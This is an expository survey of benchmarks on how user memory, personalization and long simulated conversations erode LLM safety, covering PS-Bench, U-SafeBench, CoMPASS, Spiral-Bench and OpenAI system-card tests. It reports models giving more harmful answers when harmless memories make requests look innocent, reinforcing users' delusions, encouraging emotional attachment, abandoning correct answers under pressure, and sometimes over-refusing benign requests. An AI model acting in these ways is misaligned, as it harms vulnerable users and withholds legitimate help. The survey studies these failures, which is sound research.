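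Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argued for limits on personalization in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), before ChatGPT had a memory. They pointed out that many benefits come with a matching risk. For example, a more useful assistant may encourage over-reliance, and one that adapts to a person's views may reinforce that person's biases. They proposed three tiers of rules, in which governments set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies add their own, and users personalize the assistant within those limits. A journal version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, appeared in 2024.

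A fit score covers only the users' tier, so a benchmark based on this framework would need a separate score for whether the assistant stayed within the other two. Rules that apply to one answer at a time would still miss some harm. A chatbot that reports a one-sided selection of true facts, like the one in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, could follow such rules in every answer while the user became increasingly confident of something false.

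## Controlled tests of safety and accuracy with and without user information

Testing a model on the same requests with and without user information can detect some of the harm that a fit score misses. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to make this comparison with harmful requests. They found that harmless memories about the user made models more likely to give harmful answers.

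Intent legitimation occurs when memories about a user lead a model to infer an innocent reason for a request and answer something it would otherwise refuse. In one example, a model with memories of a user's hiking trips treated a harmful request as a question about campfires. This differs from a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, because the memories are true and nobody planted them.

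### The same requests with and without memory

PS-Bench has 750 basic requests, mostly from existing safety benchmarks. They cover eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech, and range from rude opinions to serious crimes. The ten users come from an existing dataset of long conversations about everyday life.

Guo and colleagues ran these conversations through five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU), each combined with five models. For every request, the memory system put three memories into the prompt. The baseline used the same instructions with no user information. An automatic judge counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the premise of the request and gave details that someone could act on. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers.

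| Model | Harmful answers, no memory | Harmful answers, with memory | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 10.0–14.8 | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 3.7–6.5 | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8.1–13.2 | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 5.3–13.6 | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 12.4–21.9 | 138–244% |

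The ranges run from the memory system with the smallest effect to the one with the largest. Every combination of model and memory system gave more harmful answers than the model alone.

The paper's headline figures are relative increases, from 15.8% to 243.7%, which are easy to misread. DeepSeek started at 9.0%, so a 243.7% increase adds 21.9 points and brings it to 30.9%. GPT-4o mini started at 23.1%, so a 15.8% increase adds only 3.7 points. The two models ended up close together with memory, and DeepSeek's relative increase is so large partly because it was much safer than GPT-4o mini without memory.

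The increase varied by category. GPT-4o mini gave slightly fewer harmful answers about abuse with four of the five memory systems. For privacy requests, the rate of harmful answers depended on whether the memory contained private information. When Guo and colleagues added invented addresses and phone numbers to the conversations, the rate for GPT-4o with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%.

Mem0 had the smallest effect on four of the five models. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its more abstract memories. But in the one example they print, Mem0's entries are so vague ("Learned lots of techniques") that they would be of little use for any purpose. Mem0 may seem safer partly because it gives the model less information about the user.

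### Which memories matter

To find out which memories cause the problem, Guo and colleagues added conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. For each theme, they chose two users whose personalities suited it and generated five harmless conversations per user. They then repeated the original requests. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or decreased in the others.

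The published scores suggest that adding these conversations had little effect overall. Outside the privacy category, the average rate changed by between −0.7 and +1.4 points across three models and two memory systems, compared with the original conversations. Harmful answers about self-harm, which fits the themes of depression and loneliness, became more common in all six combinations, by 0.9 to 3.4 points. (These are rough comparisons, since the two sets of averages may give different weight to each user.)

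Another experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that the amount of memory in the prompt also matters, although they conclude that the match between memory and request matters rather than the amount. With LDAgent, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers 25.1% of the time with one memory, 28.1% with three, 30.2% with five and 31.2% with ten. With MemOS, the rate rose from 26.4% to 31.9%. Adding a description of the user's personality to three memories raised the rate by 5.6 points with LDAgent and 6.7 with MemOS.

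Memory increased harmful answers more when the requests fitted the user's life. Guo and colleagues had a language model write 1,986 harmful requests that drew on each user's possessions, plans and routines. Without memory, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 11.4% of these, about the same as for the ordinary requests. With MemOS, the rate was 29.3%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary requests. The increase also varied widely between users. For Deborah, who has lost people close to her and relies on the assistant for emotional support, the rate rose from 15.8% to 40.8%. For Evan, whose conversations are mostly about daily routine, it rose from 6.6% to 15.9%. Ten users are too few to establish that emotional dependence was the reason, but the results show that an average can hide a much higher rate for one person.

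### Is legitimation the cause?

Guo and colleagues looked for further evidence for their explanation in the numbers that Qwen3-8B computes internally as it processes a request. They found a direction that separates harmful requests from ordinary ones, and adding memories to a harmful request moved its position towards the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that memories make a request look more innocent, but a correlation inside one small model doesn't prove that the shift caused the harmful answers.

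Guo and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the system, before answering, picks out memories that might seem to justify the request and adds a reminder not to use them that way. For GPT-4o mini with MemOS, this cut harmful answers from 28.7% to 19.6%, while the system's ability to answer questions about the user stayed about the same. With A-Mem, that ability declined noticeably. Guo and colleagues take the result as evidence that legitimation is a major source of the problem. However, 19.6% is lower than the model's 23.1% with no memory at all, so the reminder must have done more than cancel the effect of the memories. The reminder also includes instructions to refuse several kinds of request, which would probably make any model more cautious.

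A better test would add a wrong-user control, which gives the model a stranger's memories. If those memories increased harmful answers just as much, the cause would be the presence of friendly personal text in the prompt, not what the text says about this user. The experiment with themed conversations suggests that the content matters, but it doesn't show how much of the total increase the content causes.

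### The personalization tax

Personalization by training can also affect safety. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and trained a separate copy on each user's preferences. It then tested the copies on RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The paper calls any drop in score on this test a personalization tax.

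Dong and colleagues used three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users made from reward models. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, detail and style. TL;DR has real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and they used the five people who had made the most choices.

| Training data | Training | User's choices predicted, before → after | Safety | Reasoning |
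|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| PersonalLLM | One model per user | 0.62 → 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| PersonalLLM | One model for everyone | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| P-SOUPS | One model per user | 0.51 → 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| P-SOUPS | One model for everyone | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TL;DR | One model per user | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| TL;DR | One model for everyone | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

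The individual models lost 10 points in safety and 7 in reasoning on P-SOUPS, and 4 in safety and 1 in reasoning on PersonalLLM. They lost nothing on TL;DR, but they also didn't get better at predicting people's choices. Dong and colleagues explain that the TL;DR annotators mostly agreed with each other, which left little to personalize.

The name "personalization tax" is somewhat misleading, because the model trained on everyone's preferences together lost more safety than the individual models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, its safety score fell by 22 points, perhaps because users with opposite preferences gave it contradictory examples. The results suggest that training on these preferences can make a reward model less safe whether or not the training is personalized. Dong and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't train an assistant with them to see whether it became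 less safe.

### Correct answers that break

Personal information can also make ordinary answers less accurate. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this with a test called PERG. They took multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, common misconceptions and common sense from three benchmarks, then added a preference, such as a liking for concise answers, that should change the style of a response but not its accuracy.

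Their main measure is the breakage rate, the share of questions that a model gets right without the preference but wrong with it:

$$\text{breakage} = 1 - \frac{|A_{\text{pref}} \cap A_{\text{none}}|}{|A_{\text{none}}|}$$

Here $A_{\text{none}}$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly without a preference, and $A_{\text{pref}}$ is the set it answers correctly with one. The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini, and 26% for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model.

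A preference can cause breakage without lowering accuracy, since it can also turn wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a preference. With one, it gets 76 of those 80 right, plus 4 that it had previously got wrong. Breakage is 4/80, or 5%, yet the model still gets 80 right. Okite and colleagues therefore also report how much the two sets of correct answers differ. In this example, the model gets 84 questions right at least once and 76 right both times, so the difference is 1 − 76/84, or 9.5%. Even for their more stable models, the sets differed by over 8%. Some answers might change even without a preference, so running the test twice without one would give a useful baseline.

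On the questions about misconceptions, requests for clarity and brevity did the least damage, while requests for context or practical examples did more. Okite and colleagues suspect that asking for context or examples makes models overthink short questions. Adding irrelevant preferences, such as tastes in travel or entertainment, made models worse at following the relevant one but didn't consistently increase breakage.

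In one fairly simple remedy, a model answers without seeing the preference, and a second step rewrites the answer to suit the user. For Llama 3 70B, this reduced the share of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference from 9.0% to 6.5%.

PERG shows that a preference about style can change the substance of an answer even when the user has no opinion about the substance. It doesn't measure sycophancy, because the user never endorses a wrong answer.

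### Answers that are safe for most people

A model sometimes needs personal information to respond safely, although the evidence so far seems to favor giving it as little as possible. Some answers are harmless for most people but dangerous for a particular user. A shopping assistant should usually order beer when asked, but the same order could do serious harm if the user is pregnant or has an alcohol use disorder.

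*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) tests user-specific safety with a benchmark called U-SafeBench. It has 157 user profiles, each giving a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 requests that are safe for people in general but risky for a user with a particular profile. The model sees both the profile and the request, and should refuse the request.

On average, 18 models refused only 18.6% of the requests. GPT-4o refused 31.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best, refused 63.8%. Models refused 42.7% of requests that could assist a crime, but 16.7% of those that threatened the user's mental health and 10.3% of those that threatened physical health. They also refused less often when acting as agents, for instance by placing an order (9.9%), than when answering questions (43.1%). All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about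 current assistants.

Having the information was not enough. The results improved when In and colleagues had the model first list what it should avoid for the user and then refer to that list when answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5%, but the average for the 15 general-purpose models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%.

U-SafeBench scores only refusal, which is a crude standard. An answer that gives the information with a careful warning and a suggestion to see a doctor can fail just like one that gives it without comment. Models can also refuse too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 30% of a sample of the same requests when they came from a healthy adult with no criminal record. People may also reasonably disagree about the right answer, since a pregnant woman might be buying beer for her guests and a person with an old arson conviction might want to light a campfire.

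*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by grading whole answers. The study collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions that contained no personal details. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of possible users with low, medium and high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

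The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Medium vulnerability lowered the score by about a point for health advice but hardly at all for financial advice. For users with low vulnerability, scores were about the same as for a generic user or slightly higher.

Users often mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than the score o3 gave when it didn't see the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and those users said they were most likely to mention, perhaps because the two lists were nearly the same.

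The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. When given details of someone's debts, isolation and chronic illness, o3 might lower its score for almost any advice. They also didn't test memory features, which could give an assistant far more than five facts.

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to students aged 7 to 22. For example, a sympathetic reply about schoolwork might comfort most students but encourage one who is already close to dropping out to do so. CASTLE has 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English, each with a question and a student profile covering details such as age, personality and emotional state. LLM judges score each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it identifies the risk, responds to the student's emotions and suits the student.

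None of the 18 models reached an average of 2.5 when they saw only the question. This is partly due to the design, since a model can't adapt its answer to a profile it hasn't seen. The low scores show that generic answers suit these students badly, but not that the models would mishandle the information if they had it. Jia and colleagues report that answers become safer and more empathetic when models do see the profile. On a sample of 4,000 scenarios, the combined scores of two LLM judges correlated at 0.79 with those of human experts. Both judges were also among the four models that generated the scenarios and among the 18 tested.

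### Why deleting the memory isn't enough

An assistant with no user information would do as well on PS-Bench as the baseline, but it could not handle the cases in U-SafeBench. Suppose a user asks for a strict diet plan. If her memory file contains enthusiastic notes about endurance sports, the model may treat her as experienced and agree to something dangerous. If the file says she is recovering from anorexia, the same memory system gives the model good reason to refuse. Deleting the file would prevent the first error, but it would also remove the warning about her anorexia.

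A more promising rule would let an assistant use personal information to be more careful, but never less careful. The reminder in PS-Bench does roughly this. But a nurse who asks about dangerous doses may have a legitimate reason, and an assistant that ignored her job would be less useful to her. A model would also struggle to follow the rule if it often overlooks the danger, as the results on U-SafeBench suggest.

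Developers therefore need to test both whether user information makes a system less safe and whether it makes the same system safer. With only one of these tests, a system could score well on the harm that memory adds by deleting everything, or on refusals on behalf of vulnerable users by refusing almost everyone.

### Measuring erosion as a memory grows

None of these six studies measures whether safety erodes over time. U-SafeBench, CASTLE and PERG pair a question with a fixed profile or preference. Kempermann and colleagues increase the number of facts from one to five, but put them all in a single prompt. Dong and colleagues compare a reward model before and after training, with no further conversations.

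PS-Bench comes closest because it varies the amount of personal context. The steady increase from one retrieved memory to ten gives reason to expect erosion, but a memory system may still retrieve only three entries after a year of use. The themed conversations make a history longer and more focused, but they do not follow a deployed assistant. They are scripted, so the model under test had no influence on what the system stored.

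Guo and colleagues suggest that this influence could create a feedback loop. If an assistant gives a harmful answer, the memory system may save the exchange and retrieve it later, which would make the next such request look normal. They don't test this, since they put each request to the model separately.

To measure erosion, researchers would have to repeat the same safety questions as a real user's memory grows. They could copy the memory at the start and then every few weeks, and put the questions to the copy so that the test didn't itself become part of the user's history. Each time, they would also ask the questions with no memory, because the company might have updated the model. The erosion at time $t$ would be

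$$E_t = h_t(M_t) - h_t(\varnothing)$$

where $h_t$ is the share of harmful answers from the model in use at that time, $M_t$ is the user's memory, and $\varnothing$ is an empty one.

For example, suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions on the first day, when the memory is empty. Three months later, it does so for 18% with the memory and 13% without. Of the 8-point increase, 3 points come from changes to the model, so the erosion is 5 points. A single measurement wouldn't show whether those 5 points had built up gradually or appeared after one conversation, so the questions need to be repeated. These tests would be one part of a full trial of long-term harm.

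The questions should include some that are dangerous only for that user. If the user mentions an eating disorder in the second month, the assistant should give unsafe diet advice less often from then on, even if it is becoming more willing to answer other harmful requests.

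## Simulated conversations that track belief and attachment over many turns

In PS-Bench, Guo and colleagues put every request to the model separately, so a harmful answer could not influence the next request. Simulated conversations remove this limit. One language model plays a user who grows more convinced of a belief or more attached to the assistant, the model under test replies, and a judge scores each reply. In most of these tests, the simulated user reads the reply before writing again, so how convinced or attached the same user becomes can depend on the assistant.

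### Why the order of the scores matters

Suppose a simulated user thinks that radio advertisements are answering her thoughts. A judge scores each reply from 0 (the assistant questions the belief) to 3 (the assistant treats the belief as true), with 1 for a neutral reply. Two assistants get these invented scores:

| Assistant | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
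| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A test of single answers would measure only the first turn, where A and B are equal. Their averages are also equal, but A gets worse by about 0.46 points per turn on a line of best fit, while B starts badly and recovers, with a slope of −0.11.

The choice of summary can reverse the ranking. B first scores 2 at turn 2 and A at turn 3, so a benchmark that recorded the first failure would rate B worse. B would also be worse for a user who left after three turns, but A would be worse over a whole evening.

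### Tests of giving in under pressure

The multi-turn sycophancy tests of 2025 mostly used fixed scripts. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations. In some, the model has to defend an assigned position in a debate while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement, without giving an argument. In the others, the user asks a question based on a stereotype or a false assumption, then defends that premise with personal experience, other people's opinions or supposed evidence.

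The main measure, Turn of Flip, is the number of turns a model keeps its position under pressure from the user. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 turns in debates but only 1.23 when the question contained a stereotype. A model that resists open disagreement can evidently still accept a user's unstated assumption.

*FIGS* (2026), a later test, criticizes SYCON-Bench for scoring every change of position as a failure. The user in SYCON-Bench never offers a good reason to change, so a stubborn model would score as well as a principled one. SYCON-Bench also labels each reply separately as for, against or neutral, so it doesn't detect when a model gradually softens its position without changing sides.

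*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions as the user kept objecting. On hard academic questions with ten options, Llama 3.1 8B got 29% right after one piece of feedback, 6% after three and 5% after seven. Random guessing would score 10%, so the objections must have been driving the model away from correct answers. Liu and colleagues concede that real users would adapt their objections to what the model said. *SPINE* (2026) writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply, for up to 25 turns.

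Spiral-Bench, which the researcher Sam Paech released in 2025, tests how models handle delusions rather than facts. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it has 30 conversations of 20 turns. Kimi K2, an open model, plays a trusting "seeker" who may be chasing a conspiracy theory or becoming manic. GPT-5 grades every reply for protective behavior, such as contradicting the user, and for risky behavior, such as flattery. At launch, GPT-5 came first with a safety score of 87 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 came last with 22.4. GPT-5 graded its own replies, so scores from other judges would be useful.

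### An audit of the ChatGPT people use

Spiral-Bench tests models through an API, which lets a program send text directly to a model. Ordinary users talk to ChatGPT through its website or app, where OpenAI can add its own instructions and safety filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which Paech co-wrote, compared API access with the ordinary user interface for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.

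The study used 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, messages hidden in everyday noise, and a theory of social networks. Each message started one 20-turn conversation with each model in each setting, for 56 conversations in total. Kimi K2 again played the user. For the website, research assistants copied every message by hand between Kimi K2 and the site.

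Two research assistants graded each reply for eight behaviors, giving each incident a strength from 1 to 3. A single reply could contain several incidents. The table gives the average total strength per turn.

| Behavior | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, website | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
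| Escalating the drama | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

Testing ChatGPT-4o through the API would have made it look much worse than the product people used. For ChatGPT-5, the API version looked better, but with only 14 conversations per setting, the difference could easily be chance. Kirgis and colleagues also rely on OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the website and the API run the same model.

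On the website, ChatGPT-5's harmful score was less than a third of ChatGPT-4o's. Kirgis and colleagues say that ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn, but this seems to overstate the result. The 0.78 average is weighted by strength, with a single moderate incident counting as 2, so the number of incidents per turn was probably lower.

The two models on the website suggested outside help about equally often overall, but their scores by turn differed. ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when the user was in deeper trouble. The models reinforced delusions at similar rates in the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. A research assistant noted that in one conversation ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns, but the conversation was escalating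 rapidly soon after turn 7.

The grading was fairly noisy. The correlation between the two research assistants' scores was 0.41 across all behaviors, but only 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice. GPT-5, which also graded the conversations, agreed with each assistant more than the assistants agreed with each other. The main results were the same whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores.

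The results may also go out of date quickly. In Spiral-Bench's August 2025 data for the same 14 openings, ChatGPT-5 on the API showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior. In October, Kirgis and colleagues found more protective than harmful behavior under the same model name. GPT-5 was the grader both times.

Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next. This was sensible for comparing models, but it left out memory, which they suspect makes the reinforcement of delusions more likely. The audit therefore resembles the real product in most respects other than personalization.

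### Escalating attachment in CoMPASS

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants encourage parasocial behavior, in which a user treats the assistant as a person, becomes attached to it, or depends on it. Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four users: a student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer, and a widowed retired engineer. Each starts with an ordinary request, such as the student's request for help with a computer-science exam.

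The simulated user then follows a script in three stages. In the attachment script, the user first says that the chats feel easy and free of judgment, then asks whether the user and the assistant are friends. In the last stage, the user says something close to "I love you" and invites the assistant to say it back. Similar scripts cover treating the assistant as conscious and handing decisions over to it.

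Each person appears in five conditions: one for each of the three scripts, one that combines them, and a control in which the person has a conversation of the same maximum length without escalating anything. Singh and colleagues collected five conversations for every combination of person, condition and model, for a total of 800 conversations with eight models.

Conversations last up to 12 turns, but an escalating user can end one early for either of two reasons:

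- **Refusal:** the assistant has declined clearly and repeatedly, and the user has no realistic way left to escalate.
- **Completion:** the assistant has accepted the final stage and kept to it, and there is nothing further to ask for.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the first ending in 71 of its 80 escalating conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash reached the second in 74 of 80. Early endings could distort the averages, because a model that refuses never receives the strongest messages, so Singh and colleagues filled in the missing turns by assuming that each model would have continued as it had been going. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences between models grew.

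Judges scored every reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the behavior) on seven signals, such as returning affectionate language. The table gives each model's average score over all conditions, then how much the score changed per turn when all three scripts ran together.

| Model | Average score | Accepting that it is a person, per turn | Attachment, per turn | Dependency, per turn |
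|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.3 chat | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.34 | +0.31 | +0.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.17 |
| Grok 3 Fast | 0.99 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.10 |

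The combined script raised the overall score significantly above the control for six of the eight models, but not for the two Claude models. Models from the same company behaved much more alike than models of similar size, which suggests that the companies' training choices matter more than scale.

However, the score can rise without drift because the user's messages also get stronger. A model with a fixed tendency to match the user's affection would score higher at turn 10 than at turn 2. The control shows that conversation length alone doesn't explain the rise. To test whether the earlier turns matter, researchers could send the final message at the start of a new conversation and compare the replies.

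The size of the effects depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, gave 52% of turns a 0. GPT-5.2, the second judge, gave a 0 to only 9% and usually gave a 1 instead, which raised the control scores and shrank the differences. With GPT-5.2's scores, the combined script had a significant effect on four models instead of six, and the highest average was 2.4 times the lowest instead of 7.1 times. In 7 of 24 comparisons between a single script and the control, one judge scored the script higher than the control and the other scored it lower.

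The two judges nevertheless ranked the models almost identically. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges, also played the user, and Claude models ranked highest. The OpenAI judge's agreement makes favoritism a less likely explanation. But no human graded the conversations, and Singh and colleagues describe their scores as a proxy until someone checks them against human ratings.

### OpenAI's own multi-turn tests

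Some developers run tests of this kind before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes an earlier version of such a test, in which the model continued a long conversation that already contained bad replies from older models. This test shows whether a model can recover from an earlier mistake, but the user's messages are fixed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists a newer test with adversarial simulated users. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives results for several models and explains that the conversations now develop in response to the model's replies. The scores are the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

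| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for mental health and emotional reliance. It defined the mental health tests as covering signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance tests check for replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. Neither topic covers ordinary sycophancy, such as praising a bad business plan.

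Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on mental health but the worst on self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

The share of acceptable replies also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If every conversation had 20 replies, a score of 0.953 would mean an average of 0.94 bad replies per conversation. Every reply could be bad in about 5% of conversations, or one reply could be bad in 94% of them. OpenAI doesn't publish scores by turn, so the results can't show whether replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Its description of the tests also doesn't mention memory from earlier sessions.

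### Whose theory of change

The main objection to all these tests is that the simulated users change in the way their designers expect people to change. Most of these users react to the assistant's answers, unlike those in PersonaMem and DynamicMem, but their instructions largely determine how they react.

The instructions given to simulated users differ a great deal. In their audit, Kirgis and colleagues tell the user to be very trusting and "allow yourself to be led into delusional thinking", but not to start it. In CoMPASS, the user pushes the assistant. Singh and colleagues tell the user never to have a moment of insight, even if the assistant's interpretation is accurate, and to continue if advised to see a professional. An assistant can score well in CoMPASS by keeping its boundaries, but nothing it says can help the simulated user, whereas a real person might take its advice.

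Even detailed instructions don't guarantee a believable user. In one conversation from the audit, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, reported being in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and kept chatting throughout with ChatGPT-5, which went along with the scenario.

The choice of simulated user can change the result. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), a study by Tim Hua that used nine other invented people with delusions. Hua suspects that Claude responded to signs of distress, since most of his characters had recently gone through something like a divorce or job loss. Singh and colleagues found that scores varied little across their four characters, but all four followed the same rules for escalating, so users who behave differently could still change the scores.

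Defenders of simulated users can reply that scripts let researchers test every model on the same simulated person with the same problem, and let another laboratory repeat the test next year. Real users would differ from one another, and it would be unethical to assign vulnerable people to an assistant that encourages delusions.

Simulations are useful for comparing models because they can be repeated, but the repetition is exact only when the user's words are fixed, as in SYCON-Bench's debates. In CoMPASS, only the opening message and the instructions stay the same, and Claude Sonnet 4 generates the rest of the user's messages. A conversation is harder to repeat exactly the more the simulated user reacts to the assistant, so five trials per combination are better than the audit's single conversation per opening.

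### Checking simulated users against real ones

Repetition doesn't make a simulated user realistic, and researchers have only begun to check how realistic simulated users are. Stamatis and Hull (2026) point out that nobody knows how closely the small simulated test sets for mental health resemble what people write to chatbots. They ran four such sets and audited more than 20,000 real conversations with an AI built for mental health support. Stamatis works for the company Slingshot AI, so an independent replication would be useful. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes another check, in which experts rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts. Experts can spot an implausible user, but a plausible message could still be one that few people would send.

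AnthroBench, a test of humanlike behavior in five-turn simulated conversations, compared its measurements with a study of 1,101 people. Singh and colleagues recommend it as a model for their own benchmark.

Researchers at Stanford built DelusionEval from the transcripts of 18 real users instead of simulating users. They varied how much of the earlier conversation they gave the model, and GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies when it had more. This supports the idea that long conversations make some models worse. But the sample is small, and because the transcripts are fixed, the test can't show how a user would respond to the model's new replies.

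OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale by having a new model rewrite a reply in real ChatGPT conversations. To check the method, it had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies and compared the rates of various kinds of misbehavior with those in GPT-5.5's actual use. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7. The method is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it stops before the user reacts. A more direct check on simulated users would show a real person and a simulated one the same reply, then compare what each writes next.

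### A user with no beliefs

Simulated conversations can show how a model behaved in a defined situation, such as whether it declared affection for a lonely user or stopped advising the user to get help after a few turns. They can also show that one model does this more than another under the same instructions. These results are evidence of sycophancy and related failures, such as encouraging dependence. They are much better evidence than a single answer because many of these failures appear only after several turns.

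Simulated conversations can't show that a chatbot reinforces people's beliefs. If Kimi K2, playing the user, writes that it is now certain about a vaccine conspiracy, it has only generated a likely next message for that character. Researchers could ask the simulated user how confident it is before and after the conversation, and the figure might rise from 60% to 90%. But that rise would be a language model's prediction about people, made under instructions to be easily led, and researchers would still have to test it on people.

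The simulated weeks in CoMPASS have a similar problem. The user may open a later turn as if days or weeks had passed, but the assistant still has the whole conversation in its prompt, unfiltered by any memory system. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat histories, which do span days and weeks, to estimate how 19 people and their chatbots influenced each other.

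## What real users' chat histories show

Real chat histories show how people write to a chatbot and react to its answers, so researchers don't have to guess. They also contain rare cases that few designers would think to script. Researchers have used them to test how models respond to people they have already talked to, and to study conversations that went badly wrong and estimate how common they are.

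### Two weeks of students' chats

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired comparison using the chat histories of 38 US college students. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model, in one continuous conversation. They sent 90 queries on average, spread over 10 days, and each conversation was about 34,000 tokens long. The topics included budgeting, cooking, emails and statistics.

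The researchers then asked other models new questions as well, with and without each student's history, to measure two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means approving of the user too much. Perspective sycophancy means mirroring the user's viewpoint too much, such as explaining a policy from a conservative angle to a conservative.

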